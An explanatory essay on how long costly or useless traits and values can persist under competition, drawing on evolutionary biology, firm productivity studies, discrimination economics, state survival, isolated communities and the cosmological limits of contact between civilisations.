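The disadvantages of a trait also change. Mosquitoes that resist insecticide make an altered enzyme that works less well in their nerves, and where nobody sprays, they often do worse than nonresistant mosquitoes. In one population of potato beetles, however, one disadvantage of resistance shrank between 1999 and 2005, apparently because changes in other genes compensated for it. A trait that survives long enough may therefore become less harmful to its carriers.

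Useless behaviours often outlast the body parts that went with them, according to Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*. Some male crickets in Hawaii have lost the wing structures that produced their song, which had attracted parasites, but they still move their wings as if singing. The table gives other cases from the two reviews.

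| Trait | What ended its use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to cadmium in worms | Clean-up of a polluted site | Fell steeply within 9 to 18 generations |
| Schooling in guppies | Move to a place with few predators | No apparent change after about 50 generations |
| Venom resistance in California ground squirrels | Absence of rattlesnakes | Nearly gone after about 70,000 years |
| Snake recognition in the same squirrels | Absence of rattlesnakes | Still present after about 70,000 years |
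| Both defences in Arctic ground squirrels | Absence of rattlesnakes | Gone after about 3 million years |

Rayner and colleagues suggest that behaviours last because many share the same nerve circuits, and because animals perform them only in certain situations, so an unused one does little harm. Another reason, in the crickets, is that a silent male's movements no longer attract parasites, so selection against them weakens.

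The evidence for these explanations is thin. Nobody has compared behaviours and body parts quantitatively, and Lahti and colleagues noted that biologists had measured too few of the burdens traits impose to test their predictions. The worms probably lost their resistance faster because worms without it moved in from outside. It is also easy to argue in a circle by concluding that a trait must impose little burden because it has lasted. Insects and other arthropods that no longer reproduce sexually allow a fairer comparison. Sexual traits are more likely to burden females than males, since males in these species are rare or father no young. As predicted, the females' traits seem to have shrunk more.

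### Why cave fish lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is the best-studied case of a species losing a trait that uses a lot of energy. Its river populations can see, several cave populations are blind, and the two forms still interbreed. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that the eyes and the main visual area of the brain use 15% of a 1-gram fish's resting energy. In an 8.5-gram fish they use 5%, because eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body. Saving 15% of resting energy could matter a great deal where food is scarce, though it doesn't raise fitness by 15%.

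It is uncertain whether cave fish lost their eyes partly because blindness saves energy. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) concluded in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* that selection and neutral mutation probably both contributed. Cave fish embryos still begin to build eyes, which later degenerate, so blindness probably saves energy mainly after the eyes would have formed. Charles Breder, who knew the caves well, doubted that the fish were short of food, though darkness makes food harder to find.

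Electric fish in caves still generate an electric field, even though this can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers from this that they did not lose their eyes to save energy. The inference is weak, because an electric field helps a fish sense its surroundings in the dark and may be worth the energy, whereas eyes are useless there.

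Selection may also have removed the eyes as a side effect. In cave fish embryos, a gene called *sonic hedgehog* is active over a wider area, and experiments link this both to more taste buds and to the decay of the eyes. If fish with more taste buds found more food, selection for taste would also have led to the loss of sight. But Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, bred hybrids of cave and surface fish and found that young fish with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark. That result doesn't rule out an advantage later in life, or one from saving energy, but it shows how hard it is to establish this kind of side effect. A trait's link to something useful can evidently cause the trait to be lost as well as preserved, depending on whether the useful thing needs less of the trait or more.

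Mutation alone could have done much of the work. In a small population, the chance that a broken version of an unused gene has replaced the working one after t generations is roughly

1 − e^(−υt)

where υ is the rate of mutations that break the gene. Culver and colleagues give a rate of about one in 100,000 per generation. The most thorough estimate puts the separation of cave and river fish at 161,000 to 191,000 generations, which makes the chance 80% to 85%. If the fish separated only 20,000 years ago and have two generations a year, it is 33%. So a trait that costs nothing may still disappear if nothing maintains it. The same should apply to a value that people copy imperfectly and that nobody has a reason to correct.

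### DNA with no agreed function

A stretch of unused DNA burdens an organism far less than an eye does. A thousand extra letters lengthen the human genome by about 0.00003%. In 2012 the ENCODE project, an international effort to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, reported biochemical activity in about 80% of it and called that activity functional. Critics such as the biologist Dan Graur replied that a cell may copy a stretch of DNA, or attach a protein to it, without any effect on fitness. They looked instead for signs that selection preserves a sequence. Comparisons between species find such signs in roughly a tenth of the genome.

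The human mutation rate supports critics of the claim that 80% of the genome is functional. Each child has about 70 new mutations, so if most changes in that 80% were harmful, dozens of them would be harmful, and selection would have difficulty removing them as fast as they arose. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "function", because a stretch of DNA might have a use that doesn't depend on its exact sequence, for instance as a spacer. If the critics are right, most of the human genome has persisted without being adaptive, probably because each piece reduces fitness too little for selection to remove it.

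Together with the eyes and the squirrels' fear of snakes, this suggests a rough pattern. Useless traits tend to last if they barely reduce fitness or are closely linked to something useful, and tend to disappear if they reduce fitness a lot and can easily be lost without affecting other traits.

### Waste that pays

Some traits that look wasteful raise fitness, so they can persist without slack. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that an extravagant display can be an honest signal because it is a handicap. Suppose a long tail lowers a strong peacock's fitness by 2% and a weak one's by 10%, while the extra matings it wins raise either's fitness by 5%. A strong male then gains 3% by growing the tail, and a weak one would lose 5%. Only strong males grow long tails, so peahens can rely on a long tail as a sign of strength.

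Bostrom applied this idea to dancing, jokes, poetry, parties and sport. The mismatch between modern life and the conditions humans evolved in can't fully explain these activities, because people already did many of them in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. They may have persisted because they display health, status or resources that are otherwise hard to observe.

He doubted that signalling would protect them in future. Many natural displays attract mates, but technologically mature beings might reproduce by copying themselves. They might also be able to prove their qualities with fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits. If an inspection convinced peahens as well as a tail does but reduced a strong male's gain by only 0.1 percentage points, a male who chose it would gain 4.9% instead of 3%, and tails would go out of use. Finally,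 a display can consume many resources without being worth having. Among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

The argument about inspection is strong for wealth, which an auditor can count. It is weaker for loyalty or imagination, which people usually judge by watching what someone does, although better technology might change that. Bostrom accepted that display could remain advantageous. Gould and Lewontin's complaint also applies here, since a determined theorist can interpret almost any waste as a signal. To support the claim that music is a signal, someone would need to show that less capable people find good music harder to produce, and that its producers gain enough from their audience to outweigh the effort.

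### Concern for distant strangers

Concern for distant strangers is harder to explain than music, because the people it helps can seldom repay it. It may have arisen as a by-product of reasoning and social instinct, without selection ever favouring it. Sympathy helped people care for children and allies, and reasoning was useful for most of what they did. Someone with both can hear about a famine abroad, recognise that a child there suffers as a neighbour's child would, and want to help.

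Another explanation is that generosity towards strangers signals to people nearby that the giver is rich or trustworthy. This fits donors who put their names on hospitals better than anonymous donors, though some anonymous donors may be following a habit that usually benefits them. Both explanations could be partly right.

If concern for strangers is mainly a by-product, its survival so far is little evidence that it would survive alone. Suppose sympathy and reasoning together raise fitness by 5%, and the concern for strangers that comes with them lowers it by 0.5%. While nobody can have one without the other, people with the whole set are about 4.5% fitter than people with none of it, so the concern persists. Now suppose some people acquire sympathy limited to their own country, or redesign themselves to have it. They keep the 5% gain and avoid the 0.5% loss. If everyone passes on their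 own version faithfully, the wider concern falls from half the population to 1% in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years.

History is too short to rule this out. Over 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, the slack is about 4.6% per generation, so a trait could survive that long even with a disadvantage nine times as large as the one in this example.

Many people reason well and love their families without caring much about strangers, so these traits may already be partly separable. If such people have long been common and pass on their attitudes, the survival of concern for strangers is slightly better evidence that its net disadvantage is small. But the disadvantage may be small only because the benefits of a good reputation offset much of the harm, and those benefits depend on other people continuing to admire generosity.

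## Inefficient firms, dominant players and surviving states

Nobody has measured how much concern for strangers reduces the number of successors left by the people who feel it. Such disadvantages are easier to measure in business, where firms keep accounts and government statisticians record which firms grow and which close. Economists also have their own version of the erosion argument, which holds that only firms that maximise profit survive in a market, whatever their owners want.

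### Selection without intention

Alchian (1950) made a mild form of this claim in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. Markets similarly keep the firms that make a profit, however they came to make it.

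In this account, a firm needs only some profit, which it can earn by being better than its actual rivals, even if they all perform poorly. It can also survive by luck, so lasting a century does not by itself show skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if they leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen will be playing after a thousand years.

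Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* quotes a passage in which he accepted that habit or chance might guide a firm's decisions. He argued that firms whose behaviour happened to maximise profit would still prosper and expand, while the rest would lose resources unless somebody supplied more from outside. The article points out that Alchian expected selection to produce only the better of the available firms, whereas Friedman expected it to produce the best possible ones. If Friedman was right, a firm cannot afford to hold any value that costs it money, but if Alchian was right, it can spend whatever it earns above the break-even point on its values.

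Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his 1964 Yale dissertation. He built simple models of an industry and found that the claim depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned, as he recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016).

Selection needs faithful copying, which means that firms must repeat what they did and pass it on to new plants. If a firm takes the most profitable action by chance, it will grow, but if it does something else the next year, its extra size gives no advantage to the action that earned it. Firms repeat themselves through routines, such as a standard way of setting prices. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) treat routines as the business counterpart of genes, and firms as the organisms that carry them. Profitable firms must also expand, because a firm that pays all its profits to its owners takes no business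 from its competitors. Finally, conditions must stay stable enough for the same routine to remain the most profitable. For example, buying a year's cotton in advance helps a mill when cotton prices are rising and hurts it when they are falling.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, later proved a version of Friedman's claim for an economy in which firms can pay for production only out of past earnings. Firms that maximise profit eventually drive out those that consistently earn a lower return, if their owners are equally patient. A more patient owner, who saves more, can outlast one whose firm is more profitable. The result also fails once firms can raise money from investors. In some of their examples, investors with mistaken expectations keep unprofitable firms in business indefinitely by funding them. Investors who like what a firm stands for could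 presumably do the same while their money lasts.

### Breaking even and keeping up

A firm with an expensive value has to break even and, separately, its value has to keep its share of the industry. Suppose that ordinary firms make a profit of 5% on their sales, which is 8% a year on their capital, and reinvest all of it. Another group, which starts with half the industry's capital, spends part of its sales revenue on some cause. The e^(−cT) rule, with years in place of generations, then gives these times.

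| Spending on the cause, as a share of sales | Growth per year | Years for the group to fall from half the industry to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.84% | about 3,100 |
| 1% | 6.4% | about 310 |
| 2.5% | 4% | about 120 |
| 5% | none | about 60 |

The firms in the last row still break even and could operate indefinitely, although they would become a tiny part of the industry. Firms that spent 6% would lose money every year and last only until they ran out of savings or their lenders stopped lending. Growth alone therefore removes a value slowly if it costs less than the profit margin. The value disappears faster when the more profitable firms attract outside capital or when other firms copy them.

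### How much inefficiency survives

If selection among firms were quick and exact, firms in the same industry would be about equally efficient. Economists check this with total factor productivity, which compares a plant's output with the labour, capital and materials it uses. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reports that in an average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. These industries are narrow, and *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012) gives the making of saw blades as an example. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above five to one in China and India, and Fox and Smeets found an average of 3.27 across eight Danish industries.

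Taken literally, the American figure means that the weaker plant has almost twice the costs per unit, which no ordinary profit margin could cover. Part of the gap is probably due to how productivity is measured. Most data record a plant's revenue instead of the quantity it makes, so a plant that charges high prices because it has few local competitors looks efficient. Better machines or more skilled staff also count as productivity if they aren't measured. But Syverson notes that studies of physical quantities find even wider gaps, because efficient plants tend to charge less. And most of the Danish gap remained after Fox and Smeets accounted for differences between workers, such as schooling and experience.

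It is less clear how long any one plant stays inefficient. Plants typically keep 60% to 80% of their productivity lead or deficit from one year to the next. If that fraction stays constant, half the gap disappears in one and a half to three years, and at most about a tenth remains after ten years. This suggests that inefficiency is common at any given time largely because different plants are inefficient at different times. The true turnover is probably slower, since measurement errors that affect only one year's data look like real changes in productivity. Syverson also reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive in nearly every country and period that economists have studied. Selection therefore favors productive firms, but firms with a wide range of productivity levels stay in business.

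*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes two results that help explain why. In simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison, competition among organisations took a very long time to settle, and a weaker strategy could keep its place if it had gained enough ground early on. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens modelled firms whose luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. The firms that did very well over time tended to be the luckiest, and selection could even work against the most skilled.

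Not all of this tolerated inefficiency is room for good values. A firm that loses its whole margin to broken machines has nothing left for a pension scheme. If it fixed the machines, it could afford the pensions and be no less competitive than before.

### A trial of management advice in India

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented some of this waste in a randomised trial at 17 large textile firms near Mumbai, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). The mills had piles of unsorted yarn and poor records of defects, and machines often stopped for lack of maintenance. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four months at the treatment plants helping managers introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording each defect and discussing the record every day.

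Productivity at the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. The researchers estimated that profit rose by roughly $300,000 a year per plant, which would have covered the market price of the advice in about a year. The sample was only seventeen firms, but the researchers measured output and defects every week, which made the estimates more precise than would be expected from so few firms.

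Bloom and colleagues think profit-seeking owners had missed out on so much money mainly because they lacked information. Owners had not heard of some practices and did not believe that others would be profitable. Some thought their quality control was good enough because their cloth was no worse than their neighbours', which is the comparison with actual rivals that Alchian described.

Well-run mills could not easily grow, so they had not driven out the others. Owners were reluctant to trust outsiders with a plant, partly because they feared theft and the courts offered little help, so a firm's size depended heavily on how many male relatives the owner had. Two of Winter's conditions had therefore failed, because firms did not copy better routines and the more profitable firms did not expand enough to displace the rest. When the researchers returned about nine years after the trial, the treatment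 plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but still used clearly more of them than the control plants. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms but hardly at all to other firms.

Productivity slack of at least 17% thus lasted for years in an industry with many competitors. But this slack depended on weak courts and missing information, and a firm that solved either problem could have grown at its rivals' expense.

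### Market power and a long lead

A firm with little competition has more dependable slack. In 1935 the British economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". His monopolist takes part of the profit as ease, not bothering to find the cheapest method or the ideal price. Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1966 that such neglect wastes far more than the high prices economists usually blame monopolies for, and he called the shortfall X-inefficiency. One of his examples was two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For years, workers at one produced twice as much as workers at the other, until new managers rapidly improved the worse refinery with the same staff.

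In Cyert and March's theory, organisational slack is whatever a firm pays its members beyond what it must pay to keep them, such as generous wages or comfortable budgets. It builds up in good years, and managers cut it when trouble comes. An aim funded from slack may therefore last only until the first bad recession, even if the firm lasts much longer.

George Stigler objected in 1976 that much of what Leibenstein called waste is the pursuit of something other than output. If managers prefer a calm office to a higher profit, they are getting what they want. Stigler's account is more useful than Leibenstein's for explaining values, because managers could spend the same margin on calm, art or cleaner air, or on something that isn't admirable.

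Such an owner is safe from bankruptcy but can still attract buyers. Suppose a monopoly could earn $20 million a year, but its owner gives $5 million of that to a museum, leaving a profit of $15 million. A buyer who cared only about money would end the gifts, so the firm would be worth a third more to them than its current profit suggests. An owner with full control can refuse every offer, but shareholders who don't care about the museum will probably sell. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied what happened when American state laws made hostile takeovers harder. Wages rose at the protected firms, especially for white-collar staff. Managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell.

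A large lead gives a firm slack even against faster-growing rivals. A firm ten times the size of its nearest rival, growing at 6% a year while the rival grows at 8%, would stay ahead for about 120 years if the rival had no sudden breakthrough. Size itself may also protect a firm. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* summarises work by William Barnett, which found that large organisations fail less often even when they are weak competitors, because their standing protects them. Small organisations lack this protection, so those that survive tend to be strong competitors.

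### Discrimination as a value that costs money

To test whether competition erodes a value, economists need a value whose price they can estimate. Gary Becker supplied one in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) by treating prejudice as a taste, measured by how much an employer would pay to avoid hiring members of some group. Suppose that women are as productive as men but earn 10% less, and that wages make up 60% of the costs of a firm that hires only men. A rival that hires only women can make the same goods for 94% of the cost. If the rival expands, prices fall and the prejudiced employer must hire women too, accept lower profits or close. As more firms compete to hire women, their wages rise towards men's.

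Becker therefore expected more discrimination where employers had market power. American banking offered a good test because state laws had long protected local banks from competition by restricting where banks could open branches. From the 1970s, states lifted these restrictions at different times. In *The Division of Spoils* (2001), Sandra Black and Philip Strahan compared wages before and after deregulation. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by about 3%, while women's share of managerial jobs rose. If a man had earned $1,000 a week and a woman $700, her pay would have gone from 70% to 77% of his.

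The protected banks had evidently been sharing their extra profits with their staff, mostly the men. Owners may have been prejudiced, or men may have bargained harder for a share, with less to bargain over once competition arrived. Either way, the same slack let banks pay generously and pay men more than women, and competition reduced both wages and the gap. Anyone who argues for preserving slack because it protects kindness has to accept that it also protects prejudice.

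The banks' slack lasted for decades because the laws stayed in force that long. It is harder to say how quickly selection among firms would have worked without a change in the law. Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske, in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (2002), found that among American plants with a lot of market power, those employing more women were more profitable, as Becker's theory predicts if women are underpaid. But they found little sign that plants with fewer women grew more slowly or changed hands more often over five years. Five years is short compared with the times in the table above, where even a cause that uses half of a firm's profit takes more than a century to fall to 1%.

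Competition does not make every kind of prejudice unprofitable. If customers refuse to deal with a black salesman, an employer who gives in to them may earn more than one who does not. If so, ending the discrimination takes a law or a change in what customers want.

### The deaths of groups and states

Societies compete too, and a custom that burdens individuals can spread if it helps their group to survive. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' records of small societies in New Guinea, where neighbouring groups often fought, to estimate how fast this happens. Depending on the region, about 2% to 31% of groups disappeared every 25 years. Usually some members of a defeated group survived, scattered and went to live with relatives or allies elsewhere.

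These figures put an upper limit on how strong this kind of selection can be. Suppose a tenth of the groups without some useful custom disappear each generation, while groups with the custom never do and gradually take over the empty land. The custom would then take about 1,100 years to spread from 1% of groups to half. If the lack of it causes only one in ten of those losses, it would take more than 11,000 years. Soltis and colleagues concluded that spreading a single new custom would take roughly 500 to 1,000 years, too slow to explain the many cultural changes that happen within a few centuries. A custom that weakens its group can therefore last a very long time, unless people drop it because they see their neighbours doing better without it. A defeated group's customs can also survive when refugees carry them into the groups that take them in.

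Selection between states used to be about as severe. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Roughly half the states that existed in 1816 are gone, and most of the losses came before the end of the Second World War. Losing half in 130 years is about 13% every 25 years, well within the range for New Guinea. States between two rivals were especially likely to die, whatever their own merits, so much of this mortality depended on geography and did little to select for better institutions.

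Since 1945, conquest has very rarely eliminated a state. Had the earlier rate continued, about a third of the states that existed in 1945 would be gone by now. Fazal attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported after the war. Nuclear weapons and the declining value of land may also have helped, and their effects are hard to separate. A badly governed state can now fall behind its neighbours for decades and keep its territory. But this period covers only eighty years, or about three human generations, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that the norm does not restrain every government.

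The protection also covers a state's existence more than its values. Fazal argues that powerful states that can no longer annex a country are more inclined to overthrow its government. Elections, coups and deliberate imitation of richer countries can also replace a country's institutions within a few years without changing its borders.

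## Isolation and weak contact between competitors

A norm against conquest can keep armies out of a country, but the country's customs may still disappear if enough people and ideas cross the border. A custom that suits local conditions better than its rivals can survive a lot of this contact, while one that lowers its holders' fitness everywhere can last only where hardly anyone arrives.

### Migration against selection

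Suppose a mountain village of 1,000 people builds steep roofs because heavy snow crushes flat ones. Lowlanders build flat roofs, and children build as their parents did. In the village, people with steep roofs leave 5% more successors per generation. But each generation a fraction m of the villagers move away, and lowlanders take their places and go on building flat roofs. If steep roofs have a share p and a local advantage s, selection changes the share to p(1 + s)/(1 + sp), and migration then multiplies it by 1 − m. The share stops changing when

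share of steep roofs = 1 − m − m/s

If the right-hand side is zero or less, steep roofs disappear. When s and m are small, this means a local form persists if its advantage s is greater than the migration rate m. The table gives the results for an advantage of 5%.

| Newcomers per generation, out of 1,000 villagers | Lasting share of steep roofs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 50 | none |

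A value that lowers fitness everywhere has no local advantage to offset migration, so no such balance exists. Suppose all 10,000 people on a remote island spend time on music, which puts them at a 1% disadvantage to anyone who doesn't. By Kimura's formula, a single unmusical newcomer has about a 2% chance of founding a line that takes over, or one takeover per 50 newcomers on average. To keep the expected number of takeovers below one over 1,000 generations, the islanders would have to admit fewer than one newcomer every 20 generations, or about 500 years. Once a takeover has begun, the newcomer's line needs several hundred more generations to make up half the island's population.

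Values can also travel without people. A book or a radio broadcast can bring a rival way of life to the island even if no outsiders arrive, and a newcomer who adopts the island's music does that music no harm. For values, m is therefore the rate at which people copy outsiders, which can be much higher or lower than the rate at which outsiders arrive.

### Mites on oranges and bacteria on plates

Even a species that loses nearly every encounter can last if its enemies take long enough to find it. In *Experimental studies on predation*, Huffaker (1958) kept a fruit-eating mite and a mite that preyed on it on trays of oranges. He controlled the food supply by placing rubber balls among the oranges and sealing off part of each orange. In simple layouts, the predators ate almost all the prey and then starved. Huffaker then added toothpicks, which the prey could climb before drifting on silk threads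 to oranges without mites. With the toothpicks in place, the two populations went through three cycles of growth and decline, and a textbook summary from Macmillan suggests that the cycles would probably have continued with more oranges.

Harrell and Vege's *Refuges in Time* attributes the coexistence of predators and prey to temporary refuges. No orange stayed safe for long, but the prey could keep reaching new ones before the predators did. The analogy with values is limited, because predators starve when they run out of prey. Ruthless competitors usually don't depend on gentler ones for food, so their numbers need not fall after they win.

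In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew three strains of *E. coli* that compete like rock, paper and scissors. One strain makes a toxin that kills a second, sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows a third, resistant strain, because resistance interferes with taking in nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer, because making the toxin slows the producer's growth. In liquid, the resistant strain doubled about six times for every ten doublings of the sensitive strain, and nearly twice as often as the producer.

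In shaken flasks, the sensitive strain and the producer fell below detectable numbers within a week, and only the resistant strain remained. On the surface of plates, all three stayed abundant. Each day the researchers pressed each plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which kept the patches of bacteria in place. Photographs showed resistant cells advancing on producers while producers advanced on sensitive cells. To check that the surface itself was not responsible, the researchers pressed some plates onto the velvet several times at different angles, which mixed the patches. The results then resembled those in the flasks.

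The experiment lasted only about 66 generations, because by then many new resistant mutants had arisen from the sensitive strain. In the team's computer model, all three strains coexisted for much longer, but the community could collapse if resistance or toxin production burdened a strain too much or too little.

Competitors can coexist despite some movement. In the model in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007), the three types persist while individuals move slowly, but one type takes over once mobility passes a threshold. Separation also limits how much of a population is exposed to its rivals. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* explains that this may protect sensitive strains if the killing happens only at the boundaries between strains. A toxin that reaches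 1 millimetre into a round patch kills about 4% of the cells if the patch is 100 millimetres across, and 36% if it is 10 millimetres across.

Each strain survives these contests partly because it can beat one of the others. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness and notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If ways of life beat one another in a loop, as the strains do, local contact could preserve several of them. A separate patch only delays the defeat of a value that loses to every rival.

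### When outsiders arrive

Refuges can leave their inhabitants badly prepared for contact, because a trait that was harmless for thousands of generations can become fatal within a few dozen. Like the Arctic ground squirrels that lost their defences against rattlesnakes, many island birds lost the ability to fly or their fear of ground predators, since neither was much use. Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, and within about a century people and the animals they brought, such as rats and pigs, had wiped out the dodo. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and by the 1980s it had eliminated most of the native forest birds.

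Bacteria show a milder version of this. *Bacterial Communities* describes 78 heat-resistant strains from five places in one lake. When researchers tested them in pairs, strains from different places usually harmed one another more than strains from the same place did. A model based on these tests predicted that weaker strains would survive only where something shielded them.

Foragers lost most of their refuges as farming spread. Assadi, who thinks competition forced this change, objects to Jared Diamond's description of farming as "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", since nobody chose it on humanity's behalf. Stone Age bands had no way to agree across continents to remain foragers. But farming spread slowly. Archaeologists commonly estimate that it crossed Europe at about a kilometre a year, so a band 1,000 kilometres from the nearest farmers had roughly a thousand years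 before farming reached it. Foragers lasted longest in deserts and the far north, where crops grow badly and foraging had the advantage.

We can't be certain that most foragers would have refused. Some took up farming, and a family may have gained from planting a field even if its great-grandchildren ended up less healthy. But those who refused were unlikely to hold good farmland against more numerous neighbours, so the outcome didn't depend on everyone agreeing.

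Assadi contrasts them with the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean. Before farmers had ships able to reach remote islands, distance protected foragers there as well as a strong defence would have, however few they were. That protection ended for many of the islanders after Britain founded a penal settlement in 1858. The Great Andamanese fell from several thousand people to a few dozen, largely through disease. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by foraging, but distance alone no longer protects them. They attack people who land, and Indian law forbids outsiders to approach.

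The Amish of North America live among other people but use rules to keep themselves separate. They trade with their neighbours but restrict cars, mains electricity and telephones, speak a German dialect at home, and normally end schooling after the eighth grade. Few outsiders join, so m is close to zero even though contact is constant. Members who prefer another life can leave instead of spreading that preference within the community. Amish couples have about six children on average and roughly 85% of the children join the church, so each couple adds about five members to the next generation.

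The Amish are therefore weak evidence on whether a refuge can save a value that lowers fitness, because at present their way of life as a whole spreads faster than their neighbours'. They also depend on their neighbours' restraint. They refuse to fight, and in 1972 they needed the United States Supreme Court to exempt them from laws requiring children to attend high school. A less tolerant government could end the refuge even if the Amish kept their own rules.

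### Distance and the expansion of the universe

Distances in space are so large that they could isolate whole civilisations. A message takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and a reply takes just as long. Over greater distances, cosmic expansion eventually makes isolation permanent. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that nothing leaving Earth today can ever reach a place now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the space in between expands too fast. By symmetry, nothing happening there today can ever affect Earth. About 20 billion galaxies lie within this limit. Travellers who wanted to return or send back a report could go only half as far.

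The limit shrinks with time. In about 150 billion years, no signal will be able to pass between our Local Group of roughly 55 galaxies and any other group. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. In the era of connection, war or ideology can spread from one place to others, and neighbouring groups can still exchange hundreds of messages. In the era of isolation, a disaster in one group cannot reach another, and each group may be freer to run itself.

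But gravity holds the galaxies in each group together, so contact within a group doesn't end. Ord expects the whole Local Group to merge into one galaxy within about 450 billion years. Peaceful and ruthless settlers around neighbouring stars would stay within reach of each other for as long as they lasted.

Permanent isolation also depends on dark energy, the unknown component of the universe that accelerates its expansion. Ord's figures assume that the density of dark energy never changes. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reviews results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps distant galaxies. Combined with other observations, DESI's second data release favours changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars researchers include. If dark energy were constant,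 chance would produce a result of at least three standard deviations about once in 370 tries.

According to *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), no single dataset accounts for the signal, though its strength varies with the analysis. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated 20 observers in universes that had constant dark energy on average but unevenly spread matter. One of the 20 inferred a change in dark energy consistent with DESI's. Uneven matter could therefore produce a false signal, but apparently not often.

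Isolation could still occur if dark energy weakened. Ord uses the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, w, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. As long as w stays below −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are ever within reach. If w rises above −1/3, that limit disappears, and expanding civilisations would eventually meet however rare they are. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) examined one model of decaying dark energy and found a 93.8% preference for a future that may end in the universe collapsing, which would bring separate regions back together. That percentage applies only within their model, so it isn't the probability that the universe will collapse.

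### Could a settled region hold out?

Values could be safe long before expansion separates the galaxies if there is defence dominance, meaning that holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them. The physics of travel gives some reason to expect this between galaxies. Ord notes that a fast ship needs enormous energy at launch, that collisions with dust become more dangerous at higher speeds, and that carrying fuel to slow down makes the ship much heavier. An invader would have only what survived the trip, while the defenders could draw on a galaxy of stars.

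But an attacker who wants only to destroy doesn't have to slow down. A one-kilogram object moving at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 28 megatons of TNT. Defenders may also get little warning. If invaders start D light years away and travel at a fraction F of the speed of light, the light from their departure arrives only D × (1/F − 1) years before they do, ignoring cosmic expansion. If they start one billion light years away, the warning is a billion years at half the speed of light, but about 10 million years at 99% of it. Ord adds that a patient civilisation could delay any visible activity until its light could no longer reveal it, so others would notice it only when it reached their own galaxy.

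Carlsmith is less confident than many people he meets that defence will dominate in space. He worries about arms races with agents who have locust-like values. A peaceful region would have to build enough weapons to deter them, and no treaty could end the race, because such agents have no wish to spend less on weapons. Even if the region survived, it might have to devote much of its resources to defence.

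A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the probability that space combat mostly favours defence at "perhaps like 80%", and infers that leaving ruthless agents unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The 80% is a personal judgement, and the inference assumes that these agents would take almost everything if defence failed and almost nothing if it held. It also doesn't account for who reaches each galaxy first, which matters because good defences protect ruthless settlers as well as kind ones.

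The same comment mentions an exception that could matter even if defence usually wins. Some physicists think that space might not be in its most stable state. If someone could trigger a change to a more stable one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A group with few resources might then ruin much stronger neighbours, unless somebody policed every settled region. Cosmic expansion would stop the destruction from reaching sufficiently distant galaxies.

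Even a good defence has to hold for a very long time. For a region facing a constant risk of conquest to have an even chance of lasting 150 billion years, that risk must be below about one in 200,000 per million years. The risk might well fall as regions finish fortifying themselves, but nobody has tested a defence over anything like this timescale.

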